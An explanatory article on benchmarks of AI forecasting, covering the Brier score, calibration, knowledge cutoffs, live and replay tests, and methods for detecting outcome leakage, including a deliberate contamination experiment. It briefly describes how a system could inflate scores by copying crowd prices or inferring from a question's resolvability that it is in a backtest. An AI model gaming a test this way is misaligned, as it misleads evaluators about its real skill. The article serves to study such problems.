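# Saturation and gaming in benchmarks of AI forecasting, and the automatic, refreshed question sets meant to prevent them

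## How AI forecasts are tested and scored

A forecasting benchmark is a standard test in which AI systems give probabilities for events and are scored on what happens. Most of the systems are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, and some can also use a search engine. The events range from elections and rocket launches to next week's temperature at a French weather station. Governments and companies already pay people for such forecasts, but people are slow and expensive. An AI system that forecast as well as people do would be useful, and benchmarks measure how close current systems are.

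Researchers call the task judgmental forecasting to distinguish it from statistical forecasting, in which a model extends a long series of past numbers. A judgmental forecaster reads the news, looks up how often similar events have happened, and makes an estimate.

### One question from start to finish

On 17 April 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would achieve liftoff before 1 May. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reprints the full record. People could disagree about what counted as liftoff, for example if the rocket exploded on the pad, so written rules specified that the answer was Yes if Starship left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April. Forecasters could also read in a background note that SpaceX had its launch licence and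 that a frozen valve had just stopped one attempt.

Forecasters then entered probabilities, which they could change at any time, and Metaculus combined these into a running crowd forecast. The forecast opened at 0.725, fell to about 0.65 the next day, and was 0.734 on 20 April, when the rocket lifted off. The question resolved Yes that day, ten days before its deadline. Resolution means deciding the answer once the outcome is known, and the resolver is the person or program that does this.

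Some sites get their crowd forecast from betting instead. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 73 cents works as a forecast of 73%. Both kinds of crowd forecast can be called a "crowd price". Crowd prices are hard to beat. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combined forecast of all its users consistently beat that of its best 5, 10 or 30.

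### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. The last crowd forecast on Starship, 0.734, scored about 0.07 and would have scored 0.54 if the rocket had not launched. A reckless forecaster who gave Starship a probability of 0.99 would have beaten the crowd, so the score on a single question is little evidence of skill. Benchmarks therefore average scores over hundreds of questions.

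Squaring discourages forecasters from exaggerating their confidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts from a simpler rule, under which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, reporting 0.7 scores 0.58 on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but reporting 1 scores 0.7, so exaggerating raises the expected score.

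The Brier score does not. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The reported probability affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *f* equals *p* and positive otherwise. So the forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.25 from reporting 0.9 and 0.30 from reporting 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only an honest report gives the best expected score.

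The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), remains even when the forecaster knows the true probability. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so an average Brier score depends heavily on which questions are included. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no skill on the coin flips scores about 0.125. One with no skill on the rare events who lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.1, and looks clearly better. For the same reason, raw scores from two different sets of questions are not comparable.

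### The Brier Index

Squared probabilities are also hard to read. Is 0.086 good? The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, now publishes results on a friendlier scale:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Perfect foresight gives an Index of 100, always answering 50% gives 50, and always being certain of the wrong answer gives 0. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) illustrates the Index with the standings of early 2026. Superforecasters, people whose records in large forecasting tournaments are among the most accurate, led with a Brier score of 0.086, or 70.6 on the Index. The best AI systems had 0.103, or 67.9. An Index of 70.6 is the score of an imaginary forecaster who gives 70.6% to everything that happens and 29.4% to everything that does not. It is not the percentage of questions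 the forecaster got right. Somebody who gave 51% and 49% instead would be on the right side every time but have an Index of 51.

The Institute's post at first described the Index as strictly proper too, but readers pointed out that it is not. On a single question, the Index equals the probability given to the correct outcome, times 100, which is the rule Metaculus warns against. This matters little in practice, because Kučinskas and colleagues calculate that with ten independent questions, the forecast that maximizes the expected score is already very close to the forecaster's actual belief, and ForecastBench asks hundreds. ForecastBench also takes the square root only after averaging, so the Index ranks systems exactly as the Brier score does.

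### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen.

Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which outcomes are more likely. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about whether each will become Pope. Giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everybody else. Her calibration looks worse, because one in five of her 10% events happened, but her forecast is plainly more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks her forecast ahead by a small margin, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform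 forecast.

### Knowledge cutoffs

A language model's training data includes little or no text from after its knowledge cutoff, a date that developers usually publish. The cutoff is convenient for testers because a question that opened after it should be new to the model, even if people have known the answer for a year.

Developers publish a model's training cutoff to warn users about stale answers, not to help anyone build a clean test. The date may cover only the main body of training text and leave out material from later rounds of tuning. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023, the model did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November, a meeting that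 was not announced until 8 November. This may have been a lucky guess, as newspapers were discussing a visit in October, and Paleka and colleagues do not treat it as proof that the model had been trained on later material. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is a much firmer limit.

### Four kinds of test

Benchmarks differ mainly in how they keep the answer away from the system.

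- A fixed set contains questions that have already resolved, and the tester can score a system on them at once. Autocast, a collection from 2022, is the best-known early example.
- A live benchmark asks only about events still undecided when the forecast is made, so the scores come in as the events do. In ForecastBench, which holds a new round every two weeks, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, combine market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and have a crowd price, with dataset questions, which a program makes by template from regularly updated data (will it be warmer at Abbeville on the later date than on the earlier one?).
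- A replay benchmark, or backtest, asks about past events but gives the system a pretend date and only the information from before it. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasoner*, built one from 345 resolved questions and 14,141 news articles, with a filter that hides every article not dated before the pretend day.
- A simulated world swaps reality for a game or model that the tester can run forward at will. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, stop the strategy game Freeciv at turn 60, give forecasters a written report of the position, and ask about later turns, for instance how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240.

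The choice of test depends largely on time. A developer with a new model wants a score within a week, but a live benchmark takes weeks or months to give one. Some questions take far longer to resolve: one market question in ForecastBench is whether the Cavendish banana will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. Live tests are also hard to repeat, because a system that searches the web a month later finds different news. Chi and colleagues credit replay, their own method, with speed, repeatability and protection against known outcomes, but that protection depends on the accuracy of the article dates and the stated knowledge cutoffs. A simulated world avoids this problem because its future is in no model's training data, but Lee and colleagues themselves warn that skill at forecasting the game Freeciv may not carry over to settings with more human opponents.

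### A short history

The results below come from models that are several generations old, so they don't show what AI can do now.

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a set of 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments. Autocast also includes more than 200 gigabytes of news, sorted by date, so that a model can read what a human forecaster could have read at the time. The paper's best model answered 65% of true/false questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human crowd's last forecast before each question closed. The test questions resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022, so a model trained on later text may remember the answers.

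Two years later, Halawi and colleagues built a system that came close to the crowd's accuracy. Their 914 test questions came from five platforms and all opened after the models' cutoffs. On their own, most of the 14 models scored around 0.25 or worse, no better than always answering 50%, and the best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208. The system wrote search queries, fetched and summarised news articles, had models argue for and against each outcome, and averaged the resulting forecasts. It scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's gave 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone, so the system apparently added something the crowd's forecasts lacked.

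In this backtest, the system forecast each question at up to five past dates. Halawi and colleagues spaced the dates by the question's planned closing date, not by when it actually resolved. A question like the Starship one resolves early only if the event happens, so spacing the dates evenly between opening and resolution would have bunched them into the first three days and suggested that the answer was Yes.

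ForecastBench followed later in 2024 and moved the comparison to events that had not happened yet. In its first human comparison, on 200 questions, the median forecast of 39 superforecasters scored 0.096 and that of 500 members of the public scored 0.121. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when given the crowd price on the market questions. Without that price, the best model score was 0.136. Karger and colleagues could then fairly call automated forecasting "highly unsaturated", meaning that models still had plenty of room to improve.

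### Leakage, gaming and saturation

Leakage occurs when a system being tested receives information about the outcome that someone forecasting in real time could not have had. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leaks through the material a system receives with the question from leaks through its training data, which are often called contamination. The fact that a question can already be graded can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which was a reasonable question in 2021. In a backtest run in 2025, the answer has to be No, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the tester could not yet have confirmed a Yes. A system can work this out without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

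Gaming is raising a score or rank by means other than forecasting better, whether or not anyone intends it. The simplest way is to copy the crowd's forecast. ForecastBench supplies a crowd price with each market question, and according to *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts, a forecaster that submits this price unchanged scores 70.93 on the Brier Index. Any human forecaster could have looked up the same price, so nothing has leaked, and the copied forecasts are good. But their accuracy comes from the crowd, so the score is no evidence that the system could forecast a question on which nobody had bet.

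A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best systems from one another or show further progress. Lee and colleagues include some questions about turn 60 itself to check that models can read the report. Most of the nine models in their main comparison get a perfect score of 0.000 on these questions. That is fine for a reading check, but a benchmark made of such questions could not rank those models, even if they all earned their scores honestly.

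Easy questions, copied market prices and leaked answers are easy to confuse, but they need different fixes. If ten systems score within a point of each other at the top of a table, the questions may be too easy to separate them, or all ten may be copying the same market price. New questions about future events keep known outcomes out of the test, but a system can still copy the market. Withholding the price stops this copying, unless the system can search for it, but does not make an easy test harder. Harder questions spread the scores out again, but any systems that have seen the answers will rank highest.

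## How known outcomes leak into a test and raise its scores

A test on past events measures forecasting only if the system does not already know what happened. Outcomes can leak in through the model's training text, the choice of questions and, if the system can search the web, pages with unreliable dates. Leaks are often easy to spot, but it is much harder to measure how much they raise the score. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether a good backtest result comes mostly from skill or from already knowing the outcomes.

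### Training text that reports the outcome

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a set of slides from May 2026, gives an example from the stock market. A language model read news from July 2020 of a loan to Kodak and rated it good, with a confidence of 1.0. Kodak's shares rose 318% the day after the news. The model may have reasoned that a loan helps the company, or it may have remembered the surge, which the media covered widely.

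To help tell whether a model has memorised an outcome, a tester can give it the company's name and the date, with no news, and ask whether the closing price went up or down, allowing "unknown" as an answer. For Kodak on 29 July, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A name and a date aren't enough to work out which way a price moved, so the model had either memorised the outcome or guessed with unjustified confidence. A tester can check for such guessing by seeing whether equally confident answers are right across many companies.

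*TEMPO* (2026) points out that general knowledge of later events is enough to leak an outcome, even if the test question itself isn't in the model's training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes how this happens when the model's knowledge cutoff is later than the pretend date of the forecast. Journalists and encyclopedia editors write about what happens between the two dates, and their text ends up in the training data. Suppose the question is whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023, and the model's cutoff is in 2024. The training data may include a headline announcing the recession, which gives the answer, or only reports of layoffs that autumn, which are still a good hint. Software that searches the training data for copies of the test question would find neither.

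*ExAnte* (2025) tried various instructions telling GPT, Gemini and Claude models to ignore everything after the pretend date. The leakage persisted in tasks drawn from Wikipedia, stock prices and scientific publications.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measures how much of a model's stated reasoning depends on later knowledge. The paper's program splits each written explanation into single claims and looks up when each became public. It then re-runs the model with different subsets of the claims to measure how far each claim moves the forecast. A claim's weight is its Shapley value, the average change it makes to the forecast over all possible orders of adding the claims. The leakage rate is the share of the total weight, ignoring signs, that belongs to claims that became public after the pretend date.

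When the models were given only an instruction to respect the date, the rate was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 on 1,942 Autocast questions that had resolved before every model's cutoff. On 827 ForecastBench questions that resolved after every cutoff, so the models had no outcomes to remember, the rates were 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.2%, respectively.

These low rates count only leakage that appears in the model's written reasoning, and a model can use a memorized outcome while giving other plausible reasons for its forecast. When the researchers had Qwen check its own reasoning for knowledge of later events, its leakage rate fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its Brier score barely changed, from 0.195 to 0.201. Either the leaked information had done little to improve the forecasts, or the model was still using it without mentioning it.

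*TEMPO* proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a model to leave later facts out of its reasoning when it is given a date, rather than making it forget them. Training rewards the model for reasoning that uses only information available up to that date. This may be useful to somebody building a forecaster, but it is less useful for auditing an existing one, because the retrained model is no longer the model on the leaderboard.

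A model can also receive later facts after training through its system prompt, the standing instructions a company puts in front of each conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app stated that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024. A tester who relied on the cutoff would have missed this leak.

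### Questions that give away their own answers

The question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday was hypothetical, but real test sets also contain questions that can be answered just by knowing they have resolved. Halawi and colleagues, whose system came close to the crowd's accuracy, tested it on questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The answer had to be Yes, because the question could not resolve to No until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in that set and at least 10% of those in PROPHET, a benchmark from 2025.

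If a system would otherwise have scored 0.25 on the 3.8% of questions but got them all exactly right, its average Brier score would fall by about 0.01. Halawi's system was 0.03 behind the crowd, so this difference is not negligible, but it would not have changed the conclusion much. The system would also have to work out that it was in a backtest, and Paleka and colleagues do not claim to have seen one do so.

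The remedy is to keep a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed every possible answer. This allows a question about whether something happens before January 2024 but excludes one with a 2036 deadline, because nobody can yet confirm a "no". The rule removes most long-range questions, which are already scarce.

Questions written after the event have a different problem, because the fact that a question was written can reveal its answer. To get more questions, some researchers have a language model read news articles and write questions that somebody could have asked beforehand, but the articles report what happened. One question in such a set, from Dai, Teehan and Ren, asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. No forecaster would have asked this in October, and anyone who did should have put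 the probability very close to zero. The answer is Yes, and the question exists only because an article reported the discovery. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that set are too specific to be plausible, though they admit that the judgment is subjective.

Questions written from news articles also leave out some outcomes. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a question-writing program will probably never ask about its revenue in the third quarter of that year. In 2024 that would have been a good question, and the answer would have been zero. A test without such questions makes the world look more stable than it was.

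Paleka and colleagues tested how far a system could get on such shortcuts alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer the questions from their wording, with no articles to read. They used earlier questions for training and later ones for testing. DeBERTa had no information about 2024, but it answered over 80% of the yes/no questions in the Detroit set correctly, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. On questions with four options it got up to 80% right, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers rebuilt the four-option set with a newer model and better instructions, DeBERTa still got 55%.

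Questions written by people leaked much less, with accuracy of 55% on Metaculus and 59% on the play-money site Manifold, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even this small edge may not come from leaked outcomes, because some events sound unlikely and are, and noticing this is part of forecasting.

A partial fix is to pair each question with a near-copy that resolves the other way. This stops a system from scoring well by answering Yes to every peculiar question, but the questions are still ones nobody would have asked in advance.

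### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

Testers usually check whether outcomes leaked into a model's training data by comparing its scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved later. If the model does better on the earlier questions, they suspect it is recalling the outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie show that this check does not work. They divide a backtest score into skill, recency and leakage. Recency is legitimate knowledge that depends on how far a question is from the cutoff. A model with a December cutoff knows more about the politics of January than about the politics of the following summer, so its forecasts for the summer are worse. Leakage produces the same pattern, and it also depends on the cutoff date.

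To demonstrate this, Zhang and Stadie tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3, all flagship models, on questions that none of them could have memorised. Each model got between 332 and 767 ForecastBench market questions, all of which resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff. For each question, they subtracted the model's Brier score from that of the recorded crowd price, so a higher number is better for the model. They then split each model's questions into an older and a newer half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so anyone running the usual check would have wrongly concluded that those four were leaking.

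The exception, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017 and the shortest window, from March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that window, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The gap for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.061 to 0.008. If a developer had badly understated a model's cutoff, that model should have stood out here, and none did. Zhang and Stadie attribute the original gaps to recency. Changes in the kinds of questions people ask might also contribute, but either way the check produced a false positive.

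More questions would not help. Write the relationship as

measured Brier score = honest Brier score − leakage,

where the honest score is what the model would get from legitimate information alone. After the cutoff there is no leakage, so the tester sees the honest score directly. Before the cutoff the tester sees only the difference. Suppose a model scores 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.15 after. Perhaps its honest score was 0.12 all along on the earlier questions, because its knowledge was fresher. Perhaps it was 0.15, and leakage took off 0.03. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores are consistent with any leakage from zero up to 1 minus the measured score, here 0.88. The top of that range is absurd, since the honest forecaster would have to be certain and wrong every time, but the scores alone give no reason to prefer 0 to 0.03. A thousand more questions would pin down the 0.12 and still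 not divide it.

Equal scores on questions from before and after a model's training cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leakage. If the older questions were harder, leakage could have raised the model's score on them to match its score on the newer ones.

Equal scores before and after a model's training cutoff can also result from how the questions are worded. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period into 1,643 multi-step problems. These are not forecasts, but the papers have dates. The eight models tested scored on average 2.2 percentage points higher on papers from after their cutoffs. When three models had to fill in words blanked out of the same papers' abstracts, their accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. For three older models tested on an earlier collection of papers,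 the drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points.

The models might not have read the papers behind the rewritten problems, or the problems might have failed to show that they had. To find out, the researchers used OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, and chose 40 papers known to be in it. They applied influence functions, a method for estimating which training documents contributed most to an answer. The source paper ranked first among 10,000 documents for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and it appeared even though the model had trained on all 40 papers.

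The study's closest test to forecasting is a quiz on dated news items from Wikipedia, where the effect of rewriting the questions was less clear. GPT-4o mini's drop after the cutoff shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0, while GPT-4's drop of 1.0 points became a gain of 2.8. Rewriting may well make a memory less useful as well as harder to detect, in which case the scores on rewritten questions are cleaner. But a tester who sees no drop cannot tell whether the model was never exposed, was exposed without benefiting, or benefited but had the gain cancelled out by recency or difficulty.

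### What a partial memory is worth

A model rarely remembers an outcome perfectly. More often, it has picked up some hints that move its forecast part of the way towards the truth. Zhang and Stadie calculate how much this shift raises the model's score.

Let *H* be the honest forecast, and *Y* the outcome, 1 or 0. Let *w* be the fraction of the distance from *H* to *Y* that the leaked information covers, so that 0 means no leakage and 1 means full memorisation. The model's actual forecast is then

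*P* = (1 − *w*)*H* + *wY*.

Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*H* − *Y*), so leakage shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − *w*. The Brier score squares the error. If the honest Brier score is *b*₀ = (*H* − *Y*)², the score with leakage is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, and the improvement is

*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀ · *w*(2 − *w*).

For example, suppose an honest forecaster would have given 0.3 to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.49. With *w* = 0.5, the forecast moves halfway from 0.3 to 1, which is 0.65, and the score falls to 0.1225. That is a reduction of 0.3675, or 75% of the 0.49 reduction that full memorisation would give. Even *w* = 0.3 gives 51% of the full reduction. The Brier score squares the error, so the first part of any correction lowers the score the most.

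The other factor is *b*₀. If the forecast without the leak had been 0.9, there would have been only 0.01 to gain, however well the model remembered the outcome. Knowing that 10% of the questions were contaminated is therefore nearly useless on its own, because the leak might barely improve the score if those questions were easy but could improve it greatly if their outcomes were surprising.

The formula holds only if leaked information moves the forecast towards the truth. Sometimes it doesn't, for example when a model remembers a late poll that turned out to be wrong. The factor *w*(2 − *w*) is also specific to the Brier score. On a coding test, where an answer either passes or fails, the gain is proportional to *w*.

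### Planting the answers on purpose

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie needed a model for which they knew exactly what had leaked, so they made one. They trained two copies of the base version of Qwen3.5-35B further on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text, into which they mixed news-style documents about ForecastBench questions. Both copies got the same documents, except that the outcomes were removed from one copy's set. Both therefore learned about the same recent topics, but only one could learn the outcomes.

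The experiment covered the 988 questions left after the researchers dropped those the base model already got confidently right. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. The inflation is the Brier score of the copy without the answers minus that of the copy with them.

With no documents, the inflation was −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. It rose to about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. The estimated *w* was 0.24 for one document and 0.42 for 64, so even heavy repetition left the model well short of full memorisation. Recency also raised scores. On the planted topics, the copy trained without any outcomes still beat the original model by 0.036, just from training on text about the subject. That gain is more than half the size of the largest leakage effect, and a before-and-after comparison could not separate the two.

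This was extra training on top of a finished model, and leakage during the main training run might affect scores differently. Zhang and Stadie therefore reanalysed Hubble, a project that trained models from scratch on data with quiz questions inserted a known number of times. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points. These were general quiz questions, so the figures do not carry over to forecasting, but more exposure again inflated scores more.

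The inflation was largest on hard questions, as the formula predicts. Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into five groups by *b*₀, using the error of the copy without the answers. At 64 documents, the inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. The formula's prediction fell within the margin of error in seven of ten cases (five groups, each at 16 and 64 documents). It was furthest off for the hardest group, where it overestimated the inflation because the model had absorbed less. At 64 documents, *w* was about 0.5 on the easier questions but only 0.16 on the hardest.

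"Hard" here means that the forecast turned out badly wrong, which one can know only afterwards. Sorting this way also favours the result a little, because when one copy does terribly on a question by chance, the other will tend to look better. So Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions again by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. The inflation at 64 documents was 0.068 in the least uncertain third, 0.068 in the middle third and 0.053 in the most uncertain third, so it was not concentrated in the more uncertain questions. They read this as further evidence that the formula overshoots on hard questions. It also means that leakage raises scores more when outcomes are surprising, and that a tester cannot find the vulnerable questions in advance just by looking for crowd prices near 50%.

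### Measuring leakage in a finished model

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-5.5 without the suspicious text, so an auditor needs another source of information about what the model would have scored had it not seen that text. Zhang and Stadie offer two such sources.

**A drop in scores at a known cutoff.** A model can remember outcomes only from before its training cutoff, while the other knowledge it uses to forecast fades gradually. If the cutoff is 1 December, the model should forecast events resolving on 25 November and 5 December about equally well unless it remembers the earlier outcomes. If its scores drop abruptly at the cutoff, the size of the drop is an estimate of leakage. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It assumes that scores would not change abruptly on that date without leakage, and the auditor has to know the date fairly exactly.

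The jump measures leakage only for questions that resolved just before the cutoff. To correct a whole backtest, the auditor has to extrapolate backwards from scores on questions that resolved after the cutoff, and the correction depends heavily on the curve used. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with coding problems for one version of GPT-4o, the implied correction ranged from −0.105 to +0.172.

A jump can overstate the inflation. In the experiment with planted documents, the jump was 0.052, about twice the average inflation per question of 0.024. This is partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, so the model also leaned about 9 percentage points more toward No on all questions. That barely affected scores before the artificial cutoff, where few answers were Yes, but it worsened scores on the later questions, where more were, and so enlarged the jump. The copy that never saw the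 answers also had a jump, of 0.012, which may be chance.

A small jump does not prove that there is no leakage, because two things can shrink it. Text about events from the last weeks before a cutoff may not have reached the training data yet. Also, some events that resolve just after a cutoff are effectively settled before it, such as an election in which one candidate has a huge lead in the polls.

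The other method uses a matched control, a second model whose cutoff is earlier than all the questions, so that it cannot have memorised any outcome. Suppose the suspect model's Brier score is 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.16 on later ones, while the control's goes from 0.14 to 0.18 on the same questions. Leakage cannot explain the control's worsening of 0.04. The suspect model worsened by 0.06, so leakage accounts for the extra 0.02, and its leakage-adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.12. This difference-in-differences estimate corrects the whole backtest if, without leakage, both models would have worsened by the same amount.

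The control does not have to be as good as the suspect model, because a constant difference between them cancels. It does have to respond to the timing of questions in the same way. This is hard to guarantee and only partly testable, since the auditor cannot see what the suspect model would have scored before the cutoff without leakage. If the control is a weak model that makes poor use of recent knowledge, its scores change little from one period to the next, and the suspect model's ordinary benefit from recent knowledge is counted as leakage. Zhang and Stadie illustrate this with Qwen3.5-35B. Its estimated leakage was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control, which they had picked as the best match before looking at the results, and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although neither estimate was statistically significant.

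They also tried asking each question in several wordings and checking whether the model's remaining errors followed a pattern that suggests it remembers the outcome. This can detect partial memory but not measure it, and in theory it fails when the model remembers the outcome completely. On real models, the result depended on the method used to correct for overconfidence, so they do not rely on this check.

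### Results on GPT-5.5 and other models

Zhang and Stadie ran the jump test on four models at each model's own cutoff, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. They ran the matched-control test on five models, with July 2025 as the dividing line. All five had done better on the older questions in the simple comparison. None of the nine estimates is significantly positive. The last column gives the smallest leakage that each test would detect 80% of the time.

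| Test | Model | Estimated leakage (Brier score) | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at own cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Jump at own cutoff | Kimi K2.6 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| Jump at own cutoff | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| Jump at own cutoff | GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Matched control | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Matched control | Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| Matched control | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
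| Matched control | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| Matched control | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

These limits are high. The planted-document experiment needed 64 documents per question to produce an inflation of 0.063, and several of these tests would probably have missed even that. In the ForecastBench standings of early 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by only 0.017, so leakage large enough to reverse that order could fall below every limit in the table. The results show that the simple comparison was not evidence of leakage in these models, but they don't rule leakage out.

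The matched-control comparison could also miss leakage in Qwen. Qwen's developer gives the cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have memorised outcomes from both before and after July 2025, and leakage spread evenly over the whole period would cancel out. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly negative, probably because GPT-5 was an imperfect match and adjusting for it removed too much.

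The jump test can detect real leakage when the leakage is large enough. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems with known contest dates, and other researchers had already documented contamination in it. The test found jumps of about 9 percentage points on LiveCodeBench for GPT-4o at its October 2023 cutoff and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its April 2024 cutoff, and no significant jumps at other dates. GPT-4o's jump persisted in every further check, while Claude's became marginal once Zhang and Stadie separated easy problems from hard ones.

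The only leak detected on forecasting questions was in GPT-5.5, and it was found through a better comparison. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with live forecasts from two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. ForecastBench had archived those forecasts, which were submitted before each question resolved and so could not contain the outcome. GPT-5.5's advantage fell abruptly by 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its documented cutoff of December 2025.

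The table lists only 0.034 for the same model and date. Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference to the controls, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have cutoffs in January 2026 and so may have memorised the same outcomes. Subtracting their scores would then remove part of the effect.

This is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The jump persisted with windows of 60 or 120 days on each side of the cutoff instead of 90, and it was larger than any jump at dates where there should have been none, the largest of which was 0.048. But only 60 questions fell before the cutoff. When the assumed cutoff was moved 60 days earlier, the result no longer matched what a single cutoff in December would produce, though this test was very weak because only 18 questions fell before the earlier date.

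Even if the detection is right, one cannot simply add 0.078 to GPT-5.5's Brier score, because the figure applies to questions near the cutoff and may include side effects like the learned lean towards No, which added to the jump in the planted experiment. Zhang and Stadie call it a footprint of contamination and do not accuse OpenAI of anything deliberate. They advise anyone who can wait to skip the correction and test the model on events that resolve after its cutoff, where this kind of inflation is zero.

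## Asking only about events that have not happened yet

A live benchmark collects every forecast before the event is decided. No training text, system prompt or web page can contain the outcome yet, so the tester doesn't need a knowledge cutoff or a filter on article dates. Systems can use search engines without risk of leaks, since anything they find online that day was also available to human forecasters. The main drawback is that the tester must wait for the events to be decided before scoring the forecasts.

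### One round of ForecastBench

ForecastBench holds a round every two weeks. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger list some questions from the round of 28 September 2025. One dataset question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley on 28 October. Another was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its recent 30-day average. The market questions included whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, and whether US health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before the new year.

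A program keeps a bank of such questions and updates it every night. Ten days before forecasts are due, it draws 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes the set at 00:00 UTC on the due date, and teams have until 23:59:59 that day to upload their forecasts (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*), so all entrants work from roughly the same news. Each dataset question comes with the latest value of the series, such as the current record holder, but this value is usually ten days old by the time teams forecast.

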